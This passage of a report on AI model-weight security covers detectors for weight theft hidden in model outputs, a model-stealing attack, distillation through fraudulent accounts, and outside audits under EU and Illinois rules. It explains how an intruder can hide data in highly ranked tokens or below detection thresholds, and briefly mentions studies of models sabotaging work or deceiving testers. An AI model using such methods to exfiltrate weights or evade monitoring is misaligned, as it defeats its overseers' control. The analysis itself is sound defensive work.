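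The rate of false alarms is less clear, because Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻² (1%) in their abstract but as 10⁻²% (0.01%) in their list of contributions. If the rate applies to each token, an honest answer of 1,000 tokens would contain about ten false alarms at 1%, while at 0.01% only about one such answer in ten would contain any.

The method also depends on several assumptions:

- The intruder has not compromised the checking server.
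- A tamper-evident log records every prompt, answer and seed.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the second server will check.
- No data leaves through a side channel, such as the timing of packets.

Whisper Leak showed how much an eavesdropper can learn from timing and packet sizes, which an intruder who controls the server could vary deliberately. The tests also covered only models of 3 to 30 billion parameters and left out speculative decoding, which many commercial services use.

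### Catching a patient thief

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 detector on sequences of 250 answers. Warr, who works at Anthropic, had also worked on the earlier study. The detector raised an alarm on at least 98% of the honest sequences and on none of the attacks by an intruder who didn't know the seed.

The detector failed because it classifies a token as dangerous only if the token doesn't fit the seed and the model also ranks it low. The simulated intruder hid data in highly ranked tokens, which never met the second condition. Honest servers occasionally choose a low-ranked token, and if the checking server gets a different result, the detector raises a false alarm.

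This comparison is somewhat harsh on Rinberg and colleagues, who left each company to decide how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. The follow-up study triggered one at the first dangerous token. The original paper's main claim was also about how much a thief could hide, not how quickly someone would notice. But a company needs a rule for when to investigate, and the simplest one, which the follow-up study tested, didn't work.

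Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead combine weak evidence from many answers. Their score starts at 1, and after each answer they multiply it by:

1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain, and 0 if it doesn't. The highest plausible rate of such answers in honest traffic is q, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. Suppose q is 0.1 and λ is 2. A suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8, and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of answers are suspicious, as in honest traffic, the average factor is exactly 1:

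0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

An honest server's score therefore does not tend to grow. If an attack raised the share of suspicious answers to 30%, the score would typically pass 200 after about 35 answers.

The real method averages seven such scores, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm if the average reaches 200. An honest server has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching that average, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating q brings the limit on the total false-alarm risk to 1%. This guarantee applies only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate q, so the company has to estimate q again after a significant change.

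In tests on four models, the method caught every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. An intruder who knows the seed can hide data only where honest servers also disagree. On one Qwen model, the method caught such an intruder in every sequence at 0.026 bits per token. On another, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token, because honest servers disagreed more often on that model, which made the hidden data harder to detect.

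At 0.030 bits per token, stealing a terabyte from the billion-answer service would take almost nine months, and the owner may have replaced the model by then. The method can make the theft of weights very slow without protecting small secrets on the same server. A 256-bit encryption key, for example, would fit in nine answers.

### Copying a model without the file

Someone can also learn about a model by buying its answers. Before a language model chooses a token, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of this list is the model's hidden width. The last layer multiplies the list, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary:

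s = Wh

A model might have 50,000 scores but a hidden width of only 2,048. Each set of scores is then a mixture of the same 2,048 columns of W, so the scores can't vary freely. Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and gives them scores of 1, 0 and 1 for one prompt, 0, 1 and 1 for another, and 2, 3 and 5 for a third. The third token's score is always the sum of the other two. If this holds for every prompt, two numbers are enough to produce all the scores, so the hidden width is 2. An outsider can find a real model's hidden width by collecting sets of scores until every new set is a mixture of earlier ones, then counting the independent sets.

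In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used OpenAI's interface to find the widths of two older models, ada (1,024) and babbage (2,048). For less than $20, they also recovered the last layer of each, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. The interface showed the probabilities of only a few top tokens, but customers could raise the score of any token, so the researchers could bring each one into view in turn. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response; OpenAI, for example, stopped these adjustments from affecting the reported probabilities. The attack revealed only one layer of many, so it did not produce a working copy of either model.

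Distillation, described earlier, can produce a useful imitation without recovering any weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had linked the accounts through their internet addresses, details of their requests and information from other companies. Its later claim about operators linked to Alibaba involves more than nine times as many exchanges.

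These are the developer's own figures, and outsiders can't check them without its logs. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much of Claude's ability the other companies copied.

The figures suggest why distillation is hard to stop. RAND's SL3 limits how many requests one account can make, but 16 million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is only about 670 each. If each answer had 1,000 tokens, the whole campaign would have taken out about 64 gigabytes, which the billion-answer service sends in under half an hour, so an egress limit wouldn't catch it. Output verification wouldn't either, because the answers are exactly what the model should produce. The provider instead has to identify the customer by looking for groups of accounts that behave alike.

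### Whether a file in daily use can be safe from a state

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. It also doubted that ordinary products and practices could protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. The experts it interviewed disagreed about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

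They also disagreed about egress limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to work with, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Each view may be right for some systems. A laboratory that uses a model internally can set a low limit because it doesn't need to send out much data, but a company that has to deliver a billion answers can't. The SL5 draft largely avoids this problem by focusing on laboratories that use their most capable models for their own research, which Thiergart and colleagues expect to account for a growing share of the models' value. A company that wants to sell access to the same model would still need another solution.

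Thiergart and colleagues list other problems they haven't solved. Private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough without government help. Nobody has a reliable way to detect training data that an attacker has planted to manipulate a model. Encryption may not adequately protect long-distance links between secure sites against a state attacker. If it can't, companies may be unable to train one model across several sites, because the sites would have to exchange updates on physical drives, perhaps once a day.

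RAND found that the most controversial measures were those likely to reduce productivity and collaboration. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens, while others called this unnecessary or unrealistic. RAND suggests a compromise in which more people can use the weights through restricted software but can't copy them.

Nevo argues that developing the protection early doesn't slow research, because companies need not use it until a model is dangerous enough. That is true of the daily restrictions, but the buildings still need funding. According to Nevo, no existing facility can both make full use of the most advanced models and defend them against the most capable states, and building such facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. Nevo doubts that companies will do this alone, because they bear only part of the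 harm from a theft and those that spend heavily on security may fall behind competitors that don't. Nevo proposes government-owned data centres, starting with small prototypes that run models but don't train them.

Even perfect security for a model's weights does not protect the methods used to develop it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied RAND's approach to these "algorithmic insights" in 2026 and found 44 ways to steal them. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who obtained two years' worth of improvements could train an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing power.

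These methods are harder to contain than weights because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An egress limit doesn't help, because a five-kilobyte explanation would pass through the 32-kilobyte-per-second limit in about a sixth of a second. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even the weakest class of attacker could readily exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee saying too much at a conference.

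To protect methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. At the lower levels this is close to normal good practice. At the top two it could mean isolated offices, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They expect these top levels to interfere with daily work more than the same levels of weight security would. Protecting a method means restricting the conversations through which researchers improve it, whereas a company can lock up a file of weights and still let its staff talk.

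## Audits by outsiders: the EU, Illinois and the voluntary schemes

A developer usually can't publish the details of how it protects its model weights, because attackers would read them too. Customers and governments have to take the company's word that the protection is good or rely on an independent auditor who has seen the evidence. The European Commission has been able to enforce a cybersecurity duty on providers of the most capable models since August 2026, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The value of these checks depends on what the auditor examines, who pays the auditor, and how quickly the system changes afterwards.

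### What an auditor can examine

Companies use the word "audit" for several activities. The most common is a check against a written standard. A SOC 2 audit, which follows a standard from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, produces a report on a company's security controls. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. ISO 27001 certification covers a company's system for managing information security, and ISO 42001 certification covers its system for managing AI. Both certificates normally last three years, with a smaller check each year.

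For all of these, the auditor mainly reads policies, interviews staff and examines samples. An auditor might pick 25 former employees and check that the company closed their accounts promptly. This is evidence that the company follows its procedures, but not that its software is free of flaws. If a company ran vLLM, an auditor could have approved its update procedure without noticing vLLM's unsafe use of pickle.

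A penetration test gives direct evidence that a system can be breached when the testers get in. If they fail, that is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a real attacker may have more time. A review of source code can find flaws that testers would miss, but the reviewer has to know that the company is running that code. Someone who read LiteLLM's official repository, for example, would not have found the malicious code in version 1.107.0, which came from a different repository. The results of either method apply only to the version that the auditor examined.

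Logs and access records show what happened, such as who opened the weights file and whether anyone responded to an alarm. They remain valid evidence for the period they cover, but they do not show that future settings will be safe.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change models, filters, tools and settings far more often than manufacturers change most regulated products. They suggest examining matters that change slowly, such as governance and general security, once or twice a year, with an extra review after a major release or serious incident. Software would monitor the settings that change constantly. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on and lapse when one of them changed.

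An auditor who checked LiteLLM's release approval rule in September, for example, could have described it correctly, but customers would have been wrong to rely on that description in the week of the October attack, because the rule had since changed. A program monitoring the setting could have reported the change the same day.

### How a log can reveal tampering

An intruder who controls a server may be able to edit its logs, and a dishonest company can edit its own before the auditor arrives. A tamper-evident log does not prevent this, but it lets the auditor notice. The software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the previous hash:

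New hash = H(previous hash, new entry)

Suppose a log records that an administrator copied 80, 5 and 30 gigabytes on three successive days. A toy hash multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the hashes are 80, 65 and 85. The company sends the final hash, 85, to its auditor. If someone later changes the 80 to 2 to hide the large copy, the hashes become 2, 19 and 63. The auditor recalculates the hashes from the log, gets 63 instead of 85, and knows that someone has changed the log.

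The toy hash is easy to cheat, because changing the last entry from 30 to 52 brings the result back to 85. Nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute that gives the same result with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

The auditor has to keep the hash where neither the company nor an intruder can change it. Otherwise, whoever edits the log can recalculate the chain to match. If the company sends a new hash every hour, an intruder has at most an hour to rewrite recent entries. The chain can't show that the original entries were true or complete. An intruder who switches off logging before copying a file leaves a consistent chain with no record of the copy.

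### What the European Commission can demand

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. It does not define "adequate". The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds some detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the EU published it in July 2025. Companies can choose to sign it and use it to show that they comply with the law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to the news site Arab48. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote.

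A signatory must state which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders, and adopt measures to match. The company therefore partly sets its own target. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Another commitment concerns who inside the company is responsible for managing risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) divides this responsibility into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Assurance is the closest to an audit, but the company's own staff can provide it. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough for outsiders to rely on them alone. The Code also requires independent outside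 evaluations if the signatory can find a qualified evaluator, but these mainly test the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission first used its new powers in late August, a few weeks after a series of security incidents at large AI laboratories, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the companies involved.

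Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of legally binding requests from the Commission. The first asked developers how they protect their models against physical, human and AI-related risks, how they use outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The second asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies replied about safety and security, but Mondaq's account is more specific. In mid-October the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The requests do not mean that any company has broken the law.

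The replies are the companies' own descriptions, so collecting them is not an audit. They deserve more trust than a press release because the Commission can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access that can include the source code. This power is strong for testing a model but less suited to finding out who can enter a data centre or copy a backup.

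### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* describes Illinois as the first American state to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. California and New York had already passed similar laws without that requirement.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) applies the audit to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. National Law Review expects this to cover only a handful of companies.

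From 1 January 2028 these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that the model commits without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. One of the framework's ten subjects is how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

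Each year the developer has to hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied, including whether it follows its own framework. The auditor's report must:

- state whether the developer has substantially complied, and explain any material deviations
- assess the developer's internal controls in detail
- describe the audit's methods and the information that the auditors reviewed
- name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest
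- carry the lead auditor's signature.

The Act sets no minimum level of security. A company that promises RAND's SL2 and achieves it would pass, while one that promises SL4 and falls slightly short would have a deviation to explain. This gives developers a reason to promise less. But the frameworks are public, so customers can compare the promises, which would be easier if developers used a common standard, such as RAND's levels or the SL5 draft.

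The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove details to protect its cybersecurity if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, so the public will probably see least of the part about security. The Act requires the developer to send state officials the redacted copy, and permits redactions even when they ask to see the report, although according to National Law Review they receive the full reports.

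Developers also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. But the theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A developer could therefore learn that someone had copied its best model and have no duty under this rule to tell the state. The annual audit might reveal the theft, but up to a year later.

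The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the EU's 3% would be $15 million.

Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected that audits would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The revenue threshold largely answers this objection by exempting companies that small from audits. Kudon also warned that adding requirements in one state could undermine the common national standard that developers want. That concern is harder to dismiss, although the Act lets developers follow a federal rule instead if Illinois recognises it as substantially equivalent or stricter, including on audits.

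### California's register and the White House accord

California's AB 1405, a 2025 bill, would create a public register in which AI auditors must enrol, and a way for people to report misconduct by auditors. The register would help customers find out who had carried out an audit, but it would not oblige any developer to be audited.

The White House has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). The companies can abandon the accord without breaking any law, so it would probably not qualify as an equivalent federal rule in Illinois. It could still increase demand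 for auditors more than a year before the Illinois requirement begins.

All these measures concentrate on the largest model developers. Most of the companies that lost customers' keys and prompts in 2026, such as Fireworks, Railway and LiteLLM, mainly host or forward other companies' models. Their customers still depend on contracts and certificates.

### Published assessments and the proposal for four levels

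Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards describe outside testing inconsistently and sometimes do not name the testers. Most outside evaluators get the same access as an ordinary customer. Their published work mainly covers the model's capabilities and behaviour, such as how it responds to questions about biological weapons, with much less about the company that developed it. Several leading developers hire conventional auditors for SOC 2, but outside checks on the protection of model weights are far less developed, so readers often cannot learn how many employees could copy a model.

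Outside review has made some progress. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage work. In another case, METR read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The same approach could work for security, where developers have good reasons to remove details but outsiders cannot judge what is missing.

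Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a sound part can give a false impression of the rest. For example, a developer may protect its public service well but leave the weights exposed on its research servers. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). These measure how confident an auditor can be in its findings rather than how secure the company is, so an audit at the highest level could still find that a company's security is poor.

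| Level | Typical length and access | Estimated cost | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with access to one system and some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months, with staff interviews, internal records and samples of logs | $1 million or more | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
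| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to models and relevant staff | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. When they wrote in January 2026, a few assessments had reached AAL-1. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with significant investment. Even AAL-2 would cost a company covered by Illinois law at most a small fraction of its revenue.

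The cost estimates are very uncertain, and several contributors work for organisations that could be hired to do the audits. But the levels address a weakness in the Illinois law. It requires an audit that follows accepted standards but doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be, so two audits could both satisfy the Act and justify very different amounts of trust.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

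An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose auditors failed to stop large accounting frauds. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer to have a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one for the next audit.

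Financial regulators often question an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. This limit would be hard to apply to auditors that specialise in advanced AI. If all clients paid the same, an auditor would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, or eleven to keep each below 10%, and Illinois may not have that many covered developers. A large accounting firm could easily meet the limit, but it may want to sell consulting or other services to the same developer, which creates another conflict of interest.

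Public disclosure of such ties would help, as would a waiting period before auditors take jobs with their clients. The signature that Illinois requires may also help, since research on financial audits found better results when lead auditors had to sign their findings. Having someone other than the developer pay the auditor would be a more thorough remedy. Insurers are a natural choice, because an insurer that covers a developer loses money if the auditor overlooks a serious weakness. A regulator could also pay auditors from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one model, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

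### Too few people who can do the work

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluations of advanced AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If every leading developer wanted a thorough audit at once, these organisations could not meet the demand.

TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that Illinois would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the audits, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. Lawmakers later clarified the auditors' qualifications and delayed the law from 2027 to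 2028.

Didech's reply is stronger for security than for AI safety in general. Many firms already know how to test a network, review access rights and check whether a company cancels old keys, and those skills apply to AI developers too. Far fewer people can judge whether a developer could stop a state from stealing its weights, and even the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about that. A lead auditor can hire specialists for different parts, but then has to make sure that no check is missed. For instance, the network tester and the AI specialist may each assume that the other has checked the training data for tampering.

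### Certificates at companies that attackers broke into

LiteLLM held SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certificates when attackers compromised it in March 2026, according to PointGuard AI's *Delve Compliance Failure Enables Malware Supply Chain Exposure*. It had obtained them through Delve, a start-up that automates preparation for such audits. In the same month, anonymous former customers of Delve, writing as DeepDelver, accused it of fraud. Their account, *Delve*, alleges that the company supplied invented evidence of tests and board meetings, and that its partner auditors approved reports without checking them.

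Corporate Compliance Insights reports the accusers' claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. Delve disputes the accusations and attributes the similarities to standard templates, according to the business magazine Inc. Templates could explain identical introductions and definitions, but not identical test results from companies with different systems. The allegations remain unproven. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that if they are true, companies that relied on the certificates may themselves be liable.

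An honest certificate might not have prevented either attack on LiteLLM. But an auditor who compared the keys LiteLLM meant to revoke with the keys that still worked could have found the forgotten master key at any time between May and October. A customer who cares about this risk should ask for that kind of check rather than just another certificate.

The breaches also don't prove that certificates are useless. Measuring the effect of certificates would require comparing how often attackers break into certified companies and similar uncertified ones. A list of certified victims is not enough, because it leaves out the certified companies that had no breach.

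### Giving auditors access safely

An auditor's account gives attackers another way into a company. Attackers have already exploited companies' trust in outside tools and suppliers, through the security scanner linked to LiteLLM's March breach and the supplier's login that Uber blames for the theft of its drivers' data. An auditor with several AI developers as clients would be an especially attractive target, since one break-in might expose them all. The audit report is also sensitive, because it lists weaknesses the company may not have fixed yet.

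Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the company's premises and forbid them to copy or remove material. It also exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' notes from public records requests. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored computers and dividing the work so that no one person sees everything. Auditors can also answer many security questions without access to the weights. For example, they can check which accounts could read the weights file and whether anyone has used those accounts.

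Deeper tests of a model require more access. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried a system with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that uses NVIDIA's protected hardware to keep the evaluator and the developer from seeing each other's material. So far they have used it only on small systems outside commercial service. As at NEAR AI, a flaw in the software inside that hardware could still expose the data.

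Strict limits on copying make it harder to check the auditor's work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to document their methods and evidence well enough for someone else to repeat the audit, which is difficult if they have to leave their notes behind. A developer could keep the notes in a secure room while the auditor takes away only hashes of them. A second auditor could read the notes on the premises and use the hashes to confirm that the developer had not changed the notes.
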